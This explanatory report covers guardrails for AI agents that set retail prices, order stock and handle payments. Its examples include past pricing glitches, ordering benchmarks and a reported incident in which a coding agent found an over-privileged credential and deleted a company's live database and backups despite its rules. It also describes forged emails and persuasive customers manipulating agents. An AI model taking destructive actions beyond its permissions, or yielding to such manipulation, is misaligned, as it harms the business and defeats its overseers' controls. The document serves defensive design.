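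Fortune blamed a self-reinforcing loop. If that is right, the tool probably cut prices by more than a penny at a time. A £25 item would need 2,499 one-penny cuts to reach 1p, or one every 1.4 seconds for an hour. With cuts of 10%, it would take about 75.

The scale of the error is less certain. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reported that hundreds of items sold for 1p. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reported that up to 75 million items were repriced and more than 2,000 sellers were affected. The two item counts could both be correct, since one covers sales and the other listings. But the larger figure deserves little trust, because it would mean an average of 37,500 listings per seller, and the same article also mentions only "thousands of products".

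The timing made the damage worse, as one firm was holding its Christmas party when its prices collapsed. The fault lasted about an hour, but restoring the old prices "where possible" took a few more hours, according to a statement from the company behind the tool quoted by Bold (2014). Amazon cancelled most of the orders, and some of the affected customers left bad reviews. EcommerceBytes quoted one seller who said that because of bad feedback, some sellers had already lost the Buy Box, the position on a product page that gets most of the sales.

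Penny-pricing accidents should be rarer now than in 2014 because price floors are much more common. SellerLogic also describes penny pricing as a problem of the early days, and claims that nobody uses rule-based repricers any more. That claim is wrong, since Amazon itself provides one, and SellerLogic has an obvious reason to make it because it sells repricing software.

### No documented case with an AI agent

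As of early October 2026, there is no documented case of a language-model agent at a large retailer changing thousands of prices by mistake. This is only weak evidence that agents are safe, because few large retailers let agents change prices without approval, and a company that catches a pricing error early has little reason to announce it.

The Daily Deploy's *Amazon Confirms AI Agent "OpenClaw" Ate the Pricing Database* (2026) is satire, from a site with the motto "We Report, You Despair". In the story, an engineer gives an AI agent full access to Amazon's systems, and products then go on sale for $0.00. It is easy to mistake for news because it is dated 5 March 2026, when Amazon's shop had an outage. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that complaints about the outage peaked at about 22,000 and that users saw failed checkouts and fluctuating prices. Amazon blamed a software code deployment.

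AI may have played some part in Amazon's troubles that month. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Even in the Financial Times's account, the incidents came from software changes, and nobody has reported that an agent set the prices.

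Amazon's explanation is still useful to retailers because the company concedes that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day programme in which engineers must get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, but this would be consistent with the two-review rule if it applies to all engineers.

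In a more recent case involving real prices, shoppers rushed in August 2026 to buy Jack Daniel's drinks at 80% off from the Australian supermarket group Coles, whose website and app crashed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026). Shoppers can't tell whether a person, a rule or an agent entered a wrong price, so the episode is evidence of how customers respond to one, though not of how agents behave.

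### What a wrong price costs

When a shop sells goods for less than it paid for them, its loss is:

**products affected × normal units per product per minute × demand multiple × (unit cost − wrong price) × minutes**

The demand multiple is how many times faster than usual the goods sell at the wrong price. Suppose the example shop's agent prices 5,000 kitchen products at $2.50 and demand rises twentyfold. An average product normally sells 0.3 units a day, or 0.000208 a minute, so the shop loses:

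5,000 × 0.000208 × 20 × ($17 − $2.50) = about $302 a minute

| Time until the shop corrects the prices | 5,000 products | 200 products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $302 | $12 |
| 30 minutes | $9,060 | $360 |
| 8 hours | $145,000 | $5,800 |

An error that starts at midnight and lasts until the staff arrive at eight therefore costs three days' gross profit. The shop can reduce this loss by noticing errors sooner or by limiting in advance how many products a single error can affect.

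The demand multiple is the least certain number in the formula. In the Amazon forum post *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C complained that bots had bought a £599 product in the one minute that the seller listed it at £10 to compare fees. If a product normally sells once a day, one sale in one minute is 1,440 times the usual rate. Demand also grows as word spreads, so a multiple of 20 may be too high for the first few minutes and far too low after someone posts a link.

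The formula counts only sales below cost. If the wrong price is too low but still above cost, the loss is the profit the shop would have made at the right price minus the profit it makes. When prices are too high, the shop mainly loses sales. Pricing the same 5,000 products at $250 would cost it at most about $8 a minute in missed gross profit, so the shop would have far more time to react. Customers who don't notice the mistake could still overpay.

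### Why an instruction is not a hard limit

Telling the agent never to price anything below cost makes a below-cost sale less likely but doesn't rule it out. A language model receives that instruction as text, along with the supplier's emails, the sales figures and everything else in its context, and all of that text influences what it does next. If the model still calls the pricing tool with a below-cost price such as $2.50, the instruction doesn't stop the tool from carrying out the call.

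Even a very reliable agent will break a rule if it gets enough chances. If the example shop's agent followed the instruction for 99.9% of its 2,000 daily price changes, it would break the instruction about twice a day. The failures would also cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood a unit will make the same mistake on every product in the batch.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, had met a problem with a password-like credential during a routine task. When asked to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," the founder, Jer Crane, concluded in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. The agent's explanation is itself generated text, so it is poor evidence of why the agent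 acted, but it does suggest that the rules were available to the agent and did not prevent the deletion.

A hard limit needs a separate program between the agent and the price record. The agent sends that program a product and a price, and the program checks the price against the product's limits and either writes it to the record or rejects it. The program doesn't take the agent's reasons as input, so neither a persuasive email nor a confused model can make it accept a price outside the limits.

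The separate program must also be the agent's only way to change a price. At PocketOS, the agent found a credential with full permissions that somebody had created for another purpose. A pricing agent that found a similar credential for the price record could bypass every limit below.

### Price floors and ceilings

A price floor is the best protection against the worst errors. With a floor of $17 on each average product, the software rejects a price of $2.50 and the example shop loses nothing. Thubron's *A retailer sold iPad Airs for $17, now it wants them back* describes how the Italian chain MediaWorld sold a 13-inch iPad Air for €15 instead of €879, an error that a floor would also have prevented.

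A price floor doesn't protect the shop if it depends on the same bad data as the price. If a supplier's file lists the kettle's cost as $1.70 instead of $17, a floor set at the listed cost falls to $1.70 and the $2.50 price passes. The shop should therefore hold any large change in cost until a person has checked it against an invoice. The agent also must not be able to edit the floors. After the 2014 accident, Practical Ecommerce suggested that Amazon might let only sellers, not their repricers, change its new minimum and maximum price fields.

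Floors also don't block errors that leave prices at or above them. If the agent priced the whole catalogue at exactly $17, the floor would not block the change, and the shop would lose its entire gross profit of $48,000 a day. A higher floor would catch more of these errors but also block more clearance sales. Shops sometimes sell below cost on purpose, such as when food is about to expire, and a person can set a lower floor with an end date for those products.

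A ceiling protects customers from absurdly high prices and stops upward pricing loops. The example shop could set it at 150% of the last price a person approved, or $37.50 for an average product. That would block a $300 kettle price from an agent that mistook the cost of twelve kettles for the cost of one. A new product has no approved price, so a person should approve its first price.

A marketplace may give a retailer additional protection, but the retailer shouldn't count on it. In *URGENT*, another copy of the forum thread about the £10 listing, a seller said that Amazon normally removes a listing at once if its price is absurdly high or low, but it evidently did not do so in this case.

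### A cap on the change to each product

A second limit caps how far a price can move. A 10% cap stops a 90% drop from $25 to $2.50, even when the product has no price floor or a wrong one. It also catches many of the errors from a shifted cost file, where a $17 kettle gets the cost of a $6 whisk.

But the cap fails if the software compares each new price only with the one before. After n cuts of 10%, the kettle's price is $25 × 0.9ⁿ:

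| Permitted cuts of 10% | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $25.00 |
| 1 | $22.50 |
| 2 | $20.25 |
| 3 | $18.23 |
| 4 | $16.40 |
| 22 | $2.46 |

The fourth cut takes the price below cost, and the twenty-second takes it below $2.50. A program that changes prices every minute could make all 22 cuts in 22 minutes without breaking the rule. The textbook is a real example of the same weakness. Bordeebook's price rose 26.8% a day, so a cap of 30% per change would have allowed every increase on the way to $23.7 million.

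A limit on the total change in 24 hours slows this down, but a price that falls 10% a day still drops below cost on the fourth day. Measuring every change from the last price a person approved works better. The software then allows the first 10% cut, to $22.50, and blocks any further cut, however long the agent waits.

This version creates more work because, when costs rise steadily, correct prices will eventually move more than 10% from the approved ones, and a person has to approve new starting points. The work is modest if the shop does it by department, with a list of the products whose prices have moved furthest.

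### Caps on the number of products and the total effect

The example shop makes 2,000 price changes a day, or about 83 an hour. A cap of 200 products an hour leaves room for busy periods, but an agent would need 25 hours to misprice 5,000 products. If it mispriced 200 an hour at $2.50 for eight hours, the shop would lose about $26,000 instead of $145,000. The cap has to cover all agents and repricers together, or two agents could make 400 changes an hour.

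A count of products doesn't reflect how well they sell. If fifty best sellers that each normally sell 50 units a day were priced at $2.50, and demand again rose twentyfold, the shop would lose about $503 a minute. That is more than it would lose on 5,000 average products, yet 50 changes is well within the hourly cap.

A cap on the total expected effect on margin solves this problem by weighting each change by sales. For each product, the software multiplies the difference between the new price and the approved price by normal daily unit sales, then adds up the results. The shop can set the cap at $4,800, the same threshold above which an agent may only make recommendations. The 5,000 wrong prices would have an expected effect of −$33,750 a day (5,000 × 0.3 × $22.50), so the software would start refusing them long before the batch was complete.

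In this calculation, the software should add up increases and cuts separately, because errors from a shifted cost file could otherwise cancel out. It should use past sales, not the agent's forecast, since an agent that wrongly expects a price cut to triple sales will report its mistake as a gain. It should also assume a surge in demand whenever a price is below cost. At normal sales, 200 products priced at $2.50 have an expected effect of only −$1,350 a day and stay within the cap, but if demand rises twentyfold, the shop loses $17,400 a day on them.

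The next table shows the effect of each limit, applied on its own, on five errors. The price floor is $17, the cap on price changes is 10% from the approved price, the hourly cap is 200 products, and the cap on margin effect is $4,800 a day, calculated at normal sales.

| Error | Floor | Cap on change | Hourly cap | Cap on margin effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 products at $2.50 | Stops it | Stops it | Slows it | Stops most of it |
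| All 20,000 products 5% too low | Misses it | Misses it | Slows it | Stops part of it |
| 100 average products at $17.01 | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| One product cut by 3% every day | Stops the 13th cut | Stops the 4th cut | Misses it | Misses it |
| 100 average products 5% too low | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last error gets past every limit, but it costs the shop only $37.50 a day. Good limits should keep the errors they miss roughly that small. They can't make every price right, and tightening them to catch every error would send almost every change to a person.

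### Staged release

In a staged release, the shop applies a bulk change to a small share of products first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If the example shop starts with 200 products and waits half an hour, the $2.50 error costs about $360 instead of $9,060. Keeping the old prices for that half hour would cost the shop no more than $125, even if all its costs had just risen by $1 a unit.

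If all 200 test products are kettles, the test will not reveal an error in the price of saucepans. With a random selection, the chance of missing an error completely is (1 − f)²⁰⁰, where f is the share of prices in the whole change that are wrong. That chance is about 13% if 1% of prices are wrong, and 82% if 0.1% are wrong.

Half an hour of sales also reveals only large changes in demand. Two hundred average products normally sell a total of 1.25 units in that time. If demand rises twentyfold, they sell 25, which is easy to notice. But if prices are 5% too low and sales rise by only 10%, the shop would need about 400 sales to tell that increase from ordinary variation, which would take 200 average products almost a week.

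Someone should therefore read the first 200 prices as well as watch the sales. Reading them at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, about as long as the waiting period.

An online shop should introduce a bulk price change a few products at a time and show every customer the same price. Introducing it a few customers at a time would mean that two people see different prices for the same kettle, which raises legal and ethical questions. A chain of physical shops can start with a few stores.

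### A second approval

Some price changes, such as a half-price sale, will exceed the limits for good reasons, and a person then has to decide whether to approve them. At Walmart, store employees approve ordinary changes too, according to Chowhound's *Are Your Groceries Being Priced By AI?*

An approver with some knowledge of the products will catch a $2.50 kettle but probably not one that is 5% too cheap. If the agent writes the summary that approvers see, it may describe the change it intended to make instead of the one it actually requested. The approval screen should therefore show the old prices from the price record and the new ones from the request itself.

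Approval works only if the number of requests is manageable. Reading all 2,000 of the example shop's daily changes would take more than five and a half hours, and anyone doing it daily would soon stop paying attention. It makes more sense to let the fixed limits handle routine changes and have people review only the exceptions. Staff who change prices by hand should face the same limits, since the seller who listed a £599 product at £10 did so deliberately, without an agent.

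### Automatic stops and rollback

An automatic stop blocks further price changes when the software detects something abnormal, such as a sudden rise in sales below cost. It must work without a person, because prices can go wrong when staff are away, for example at a Christmas party. It must also cut off the agent's access to prices, because the agent might not obey a message asking it to stop.

False alarms cost little. If the shop freezes its prices for an hour by mistake, the prices are an hour out of date, which would cost it at most $250 if every supplier had just added $1 to its costs. The shop can therefore set the stop to trigger easily, except perhaps in the hours when a big sale starts or ends.

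Blocking new changes leaves the existing wrong prices on the website, where the example shop would keep losing $302 a minute. The stop should therefore also take the affected products off sale. Withdrawing all 5,000 would cost the shop only about $8 a minute in missed gross profit.

The shop can then roll back to the last prices known to be right. To do that, it needs a complete copy of the price record from before the change, stored where the agent can't reach it. PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so the agent's command deleted both. The company first had to work from a three-month-old copy. Two days later its hosting provider recovered the data from internal emergency backups that customers could not normally use, according to *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The provider now requires confirmation before every deletion.

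The other limits can block or slow a rollback. Returning a kettle from $2.50 to $25 is a 900% increase, so a 10% cap measured from the current price would block it, and an hourly cap would mean restoring 5,000 prices took 25 hours. Rollback needs an exemption from these caps that only people and the automatic stop can use, and only to restore stored prices. Before restoring any prices, the shop should also switch off the program that changed them, or the program will make the same changes again.

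Rollback is least useful against slow errors. If prices have drifted for six weeks, yesterday's saved prices are wrong too, and restoring an older copy would undo six weeks of correct changes. Rollback also doesn't affect orders that customers have already placed. MediaWorld contacted its iPad buyers 11 days after the sale, when some already had the tablets.

### Knight Capital and the rules for securities trading

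Financial markets have much more experience with automatic stops. Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, put new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in October 2013 that Knight had made some four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

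That order describes two failures that would be familiar to a retailer. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that would block orders. When Knight attempted a rollback, its staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well.

The main American rule, the SEC's market access rule, predates the accident. Since 2011 it has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to reject those that exceed preset financial limits or look erroneous in price or size. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. Since April 2013, exchanges have also used price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is typically 5% for the largest companies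 during most of the day, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays stuck at the edge of the band. The European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function since 2018, which can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

These rules closely resemble the limits a retailer can set for itself. The market access rule works like a floor combined with a cap on total effect, and a price band is a cap on change. But retailers have no comparable duty to set such limits, and the comparison also fails in other ways.

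Price bands need a reliable reference price. A heavily traded share gets a new one every few seconds, but a kettle that sells once every three days has none. The closest substitutes are the kettle's cost and the last price a person approved, and both may be out of date.

A trading pause also stops trades, whereas freezing a shop's prices lets customers keep buying at the wrong ones. To match the effect of a trading pause, a retailer would have to take the products off sale. Exchanges can also cancel clearly erroneous trades under rules their members have accepted in advance, although in Knight's case they did so for only six stocks. A retailer sells to the public, so its right to cancel orders depends on contract and consumer law.

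The retailer's stock can limit its losses, whereas Knight's software could keep trading shares for as long as the market accepted its orders. If the example shop has ten units of each of the 5,000 mispriced products and takes no orders for goods it doesn't have, it can lose at most $725,000 (50,000 units × $14.50), or about 15 days' gross profit. The maximum is lower for a shop that carries less stock.

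## Limiting stock orders

A shop that carries less stock loses less when a price is wrong, but it runs out more often on ordinary days. The right amount depends on what the shop loses by running out and what it loses on leftover goods. Price directly affects the loss from running out, so an agent that changes a price also changes how much the shop should order.

### The newsvendor rule

The basic rule takes its name from a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few costs the seller the profit on a sale (the shortage cost). Each paper too many costs what the seller paid for it, less any scrap value (the surplus cost). The best order is the level of demand, Q, at which:

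**probability that demand is Q or less = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)**

At that level, the expected gain from one more paper equals the expected loss from it.

Suppose the example shop sells a hamper of fresh food that costs $17, sells for $25 and is worth $5 if nobody buys it in time. Demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A missed sale costs the shop $8 and an unsold hamper costs it $12, so the ratio is 8 ÷ (8 + 12), or 0.4. Demand is 95 (100 − 0.25 × 20) or less about 40% of the time, so the shop should order 95 hampers.

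Now suppose an agent cuts the price to $20 and mean demand rises to 130. A missed sale then costs only $3, so the ratio falls to 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2, and the best order is 130 − 0.84 × 20, or about 113.

| | Price of $25 | Price of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean demand | 100 | 130 |
| Shortage cost | $8 | $3 |
| Surplus cost | $12 | $12 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Best order | 95 | 113 |
| Expected profit | $645 | $306 |

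The order is right in both columns, but the price cut more than halves the expected profit. A reviewer could miss this by checking only the order, since 113 hampers is reasonable for an expected demand of 130, or only the price, since the cut raises sales by 30%. The shop has to check the price and the order together, and how long the price will last. If the price returns to $25 before the 113 hampers arrive, the expected profit is about $64 lower than with an order of 95.

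The rule also gives a simple test for pricing errors. When the price is below cost, the best order is zero because the shop would lose money on every new unit it bought.

Kettles don't spoil, so a surplus kettle mainly costs the shop storage and the use of its money until it sells. The ratio is therefore much closer to 1, and the shop should stock more than it expects to sell before the next delivery.

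### How well agents order stock

Researchers have tested language-model agents on such decisions in simulations. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a whole supermarket, including its prices. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) set five narrower ordering tasks, and *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) set a single long one with hidden problems such as a failing supplier. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced InventoryBench, a test for comparing agents with a standard ordering formula.

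| Test | Task | Models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailBench | A supermarket with 96 products, for 180 days | Seven, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A fixed set of rules with access to hidden data |
| AIM-Bench | Five tasks, from one product to a supply network | Five, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | The best possible order, in some tasks known only in hindsight |
| STOCKTAKE | One imported product, for 26 weeks, in 50 versions | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.5 | A simple formula, and a statistical program that sees the same weekly data |
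| InventoryBench | 1,320 single-product cases | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4.1 Fast | A standard ordering formula |

Each agent started the supermarket with 30,000 in cash and paid 600 a day in rent. Only two of the seven agents, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept it open for all 180 days, and the others failed between day 58 and day 130. GPT-5.5 did best but finished with a net worth of about 24,400, less than it started with, while the fixed rules reached 131,500. The comparison is partly unfair to the agents, because the rules had access to each supplier's true quality, which the agents had to infer from returns and reviews.

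Some agents ordered stock without looking up the information they needed. Zhang and colleagues checked whether an agent had looked at the relevant information on the same day as each decision. For an order, that meant stock levels, recent sales, suppliers' prices and some sign of their quality. GPT-5.5 had looked at all the relevant information for 97% of its decisions, and Grok 4.3 for none.

Agents that had the information often used it poorly. Across all the runs, agents placed 55.6% of order lines with the cheapest supplier and only 21.5% with the best one, although poor quality led to returns and bad reviews. GPT-5.5's prices were on average 18% away from the most profitable price in the sales history.

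The agents also had no lasting policy for the whole product range. They repriced or reordered between one and eight products a day, while the fixed rules acted on 38. Even the most attentive agent missed a third of the products that were selling best or had run out. GPT-5.5 returned within a week to only 44% of the products it had acted on. This would matter more in the example shop, which has 20,000 products.

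*STOCKTAKE* measures separately whether an agent notices a problem and how well it responds. The agent had to explain its order in writing every week, so Deb and Krishnan could check whether it had recognised a problem such as congestion at the port. They scored costs on a scale where 0 matches a formula that doesn't use warning signs and 1 matches the statistical program. All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their cost scores varied widely. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, while Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23, which means that the last two spent more than the formula.

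The agents sometimes ordered too little and sometimes too much. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed congestion at the port but later stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty, because it counted 104 units delayed by that congestion as adequate stock. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit, when customers wanted about 20 a week. The closure soon ended, but the agent still had to pay for the extra stock.

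### Biased quantities

Agents can also choose a poor quantity when nothing unusual has happened. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly a model's order stays near average demand, using the formula:

**order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)**

A model with an α of 0 orders the right amount, and one with an α of 1 orders average demand whatever the costs. GPT-4o's α was 0.925 in one version of the task and 1 in another, GPT-4.1's was about 0.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward average demand. At the $20 price, an agent with an α of 1 would order 130 hampers instead of 113, which would lower the expected profit from $306 to $270. Prompting Qwen 2.5 to reflect before answering cut its α from 0.7 to 0.255.

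Those models are old, but Gemini 3 Flash, a newer one, had a related weakness in InventoryBench. When Baek and colleagues raised the newsvendor ratio from 0.5 to 0.95, the formula had stock left over in 60% of periods instead of 47%. Gemini 3 Flash, ordering by itself, had stock left over in 74% of periods at the low ratio and 76% at the high one. It overstocked when surplus was expensive and hardly adjusted when surplus became cheap. A price cut changes this ratio, so an agent with this weakness could respond to the higher demand but overlook the lower margin.

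Combining the model with the formula gave the best results. Baek and colleagues scored each method by its profit as a share of what perfect foresight would have earned. The formula scored 0.445, Gemini 3 Flash 0.494, and Gemini 3 Flash with the formula's recommendation 0.538. The benefit depends on the model, since *SabreAgent* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini scored only 0.461 with the same help. The formula did better than the model when demand was stable, but worse when some orders never arrived, because it kept counting them as stock on the way.

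People improved the results further when they made the final decision. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three products, people who saw both recommendations and then chose the order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model and formula without them. When people only gave the agent general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, so occasional supervision did not measurably improve the results.

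None of these scores is an estimate of how often an agent would fail in a real shop. The supermarket's sales data come from the 1990s, and Zhang and colleagues reported only the best run of each model. Deb and Krishnan ran each model once on each version of their task. In InventoryBench, the agents could see how many customers wanted a product even after it sold out, which a real shop rarely knows. None of the tests included a pricing error or compared the agents with a retailer's own buyers. The kinds of mistake the agents made deserve more weight than the scores, because similar mistakes, such as Andon Market's surplus candles, occurred in real trials.

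### From a wrong price to an excess order

A pricing error can keep causing damage after the shop has corrected it, because the forecast still uses the sales made at the wrong price. Suppose the example shop sells ten kettles a day and orders once a week. It aims to have 30 days' sales (300 kettles) on hand or on order, so in a normal week it sells 70 and orders 70.

One night the price drops to $2.50 for eight hours and demand rises twentyfold. The shop sells about 67 kettles in those hours and 133 over the whole week. The ordering program then makes this calculation:

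- forecast from the last seven days: 133 ÷ 7 = 19 a day
- new target: 19 × 30 = 570 kettles
- on hand or on order: 300 − 133 = 167 kettles
- order: 570 − 167 = 403 kettles

The shop needs 133 of these kettles to replace what it sold. The other 270 result from the false forecast and cost $4,590, compared with about $970 lost on the cheap sales. The shop will recover most of the $4,590 because it will eventually sell the kettles. If they were fresh hampers, it would lose $12 of every $17 spent.

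Cancelling the customers' orders would put the kettles back into the stock record, but the forecast would still be 19 a day unless somebody also corrected the sales history.

An agent that controls both prices and orders can keep the error going. It may respond to the surplus by marking the kettles down, which raises sales again. If the forecast ignores the price of each sale, the agent treats the increase as new demand and orders still more. The reverse can happen when a product runs out. The shop records no sales, the forecast falls, and the next order is too small.

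### How order swings grow along a supply chain

In the kettle example, the forecast returns to normal a week after the error, leaving the shop with far too much stock. Its weekly orders run 70, 403, 0, 0, 0, 10, 70. Customers behaved unusually for only eight hours, but the supplier receives an order almost six times the normal size and then nothing for three weeks. If the supplier uses the same method to order from a factory, the factory's orders swing even more. This growth in order swings is called the bullwhip effect, and fluctuating prices are one of its established causes.

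Researchers usually study stock ordering with the Beer Game, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents. With the best model and set-up, average costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams. But when the researchers repeated a game with identical customer demand, the agents' orders could differ considerably. These differences grew over time and were larger for roles closer to the factory. With earlier models, total cost varied between identical games by 13% to 46% of the average, depending on the model.

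Other tests also found the effect. Zhao and colleagues measured it by dividing the variability of a supplier's orders by the variability of its customer's orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the worst ratios, 19 and 29, although it showed no bias in the newsvendor task. A good result on single orders is therefore not evidence that an agent will order steadily. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), agents' orders varied much less than people's orders did in earlier studies, but the swings still grew along the chain.

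Sharing information helped in both tests. For Qwen 2.5, it reduced one ratio from 13.8 to 4.5. A retailer can share its actual sales with suppliers and tell them when a large order resulted from a mistake.

### Caps on value and weeks of cover

The limits below are recommended practice, and most of the evidence for them comes from simulations. As with prices, a separate program has to enforce them, and the agent must be able to send orders only through that program.

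A cap on the value of an order limits the money at risk. The example shop allows an agent to risk a loss of up to $4,800 without approval. If the shop can clear surplus kettles at half their cost, a $9,600 order of kettles can lose at most that amount. Surplus hampers lose $12 of their $17 cost, so an order of 400 hampers, costing $6,800, reaches the same limit. The program should apply the cap to the total of all recent orders for a product, because an agent could otherwise split a large order into several small ones.

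The second cap limits weeks of cover, because value alone is a poor guide for slow-selling products. Weeks of cover is the stock on hand, on order and in the new request, divided by normal weekly sales. With a six-week cap, the shop that sells 70 kettles a week could have at most 420 on hand or on order. After the pricing error, it would order 253 instead of 403, and the surplus would fall from 270 to 120.

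This works only if the program estimates normal sales from a reliable record. If it uses the week of the error, when the shop sold 133 kettles, 570 kettles look like 4.3 weeks of cover and the full order passes. Median daily sales over the past four weeks are a safer measure, because one unusual night hardly affects them.

Counting stock already on order matters too. *STOCKTAKE* limited each order to 100 units, or about five weeks' normal sales, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro still accumulated 197 units, almost ten weeks' worth, by placing several orders within the limit.

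A well-chosen cap need not make ordinary ordering worse. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) compares ordering rules on a standard set of problems. A rule that always orders up to a target cost 3.5% more than the optimum on average, and adding a cap reduced the excess to 0.7%. Ordering a constant amount cost 47.4% more than the optimum, which suggests that a cap so tight that every order reaches it could be expensive. The capped rule used the best cap found for each problem, so a shop that guesses its cap should expect a smaller benefit.

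### Budgets and supplier lists

A purchasing budget limits the total when many orders are each a little too large. Long and colleagues gave each agent in the Beer Game a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. The budgets worked especially well against the very large orders that agents placed after running out of stock.

The example shop normally buys $714,000 worth of goods a week, so a budget 10% above that would be $785,400. The extra $71,400 is still enough for a serious mistake with one product, so the shop also needs the other caps. Each department should have its own budget. Otherwise, an agent that overspends on kettles on Monday may have nothing left for fresh food on Friday. The shop needs separate limits on how it pays its suppliers.

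A supplier list restricts the agent to companies that a person has approved. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent usually picked the cheapest supplier, which would do less harm if the shop had already removed the bad ones. The list should also record each supplier's case size and delivery time, so that the program can reject an order for 12 cases when the shop needs 12 kettles. Important products need a second approved supplier in case the first one fails.

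### Time to cancel and time to sell

The shop can hold each order for a few hours before it becomes binding, or agree with suppliers on a period of free cancellation. If an overnight pricing error affects an order that is held until noon, staff can cancel it in the morning. If the shop sells ten kettles a day, a half-day delay means keeping about five more in reserve, at a cost of $85. Orders for fresh food often can't wait that long, so they need tighter caps instead.

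During the delay, the program should check the order against the product's current price and the date that price ends. It should hold any order for a product priced below cost, and any order that relies on a promotion that will end before the stock arrives. An automatic stop on prices should also freeze unsent orders for the same products.

For perishable goods, an expiry check limits the order to what the shop can sell before the goods go off. If a shop sells 20 hampers a day and they keep for five days, it can sell 100 in that time. If 30 older ones will still be on the shelf when the delivery comes, it should order at most 70. In *RetailBench*, 6.6% of the units that left Qwen3.5's stock had expired, compared with 0.6% under the fixed rules. But a shop can waste little and still fail, as MiniMax-M2.5's did after 73 days with only 0.5% waste.

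### Keeping false sales out of the forecast

Once the shop knows that a price was wrong, it should mark the affected sales and replace them in the forecast with normal sales for those hours. If it instead entered zero for the kettle's sales for the whole day, the forecast would fall to 8.6 a day and the target to 257, so the shop would order 43 too few. The real sales must stay in the stock record, because those kettles have left the warehouse.

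A person or the automatic stop should mark the sales, because an agent that marked them itself could remove evidence of its own mistakes. Sales from a deliberate promotion should stay in the history with their price. The forecast may still be slightly too high for a while after an error, because some people who bought a kettle for $2.50 would otherwise have bought one later.

Order limits don't catch orders the agent fails to place, so the shop also needs an alarm for products that will run out before the next delivery. The alarm should ignore overdue shipments, but the cap on stock cover should include them because they may all arrive at once. If Claude Sonnet 5's simulated importer had used such an alarm, a person would have learned that the shelves were empty while the agent was still counting on 104 units that had not arrived.

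## Limiting access to payments and accounts

A purchase order commits the shop to buy, but the money leaves only when somebody pays the supplier's invoice. If the agent that placed a bad order can also pay for it, the shop loses its last chance to catch the mistake while it still has the money. A retail agent may hold five powers of this kind:

| Power | Likely mistake | Likely misuse | Can the shop reverse it? |
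|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | Paying the same invoice twice | A fake invoice | A bank transfer, only if the recipient or its bank cooperates |
| Charging customers | Charging a card twice | A charge the customer never agreed to | Yes, by refund, but the customer is short of money until then |
| Refunding customers | Refunding more than the customer paid | A false claim that the goods never arrived | Rarely |
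| Issuing credit or discount codes | A code that works any number of times | Customers who talk the agent into a code and share it | Yes, until a customer uses it |
| Changing bank details | Saving a new account under the wrong supplier | A forged email that announces a new account | The details yes, payments already sent rarely |

Changing bank details is the most dangerous of these, although it moves no money itself. Suppose one supplier provides 5% of the example shop's goods, worth $5,100 a day, and a forged email leads an agent to replace the supplier's account number. If the real supplier waits 30 days before complaining, the shop will have sent $153,000 to a stranger and will still owe the supplier the same amount. A spending limit would not stop these payments, because each one looks normal. An agent should only recommend such a change, and a person should confirm it by calling a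 phone number the shop already had on file.

Discount codes are easier to cancel but spread faster. A 25% code costs the shop $6.25 on an average product, so if every customer used it, the shop would lose $37,500 a day. If the code expires after 100 uses and each use covers one average product, the shop can lose at most $625.

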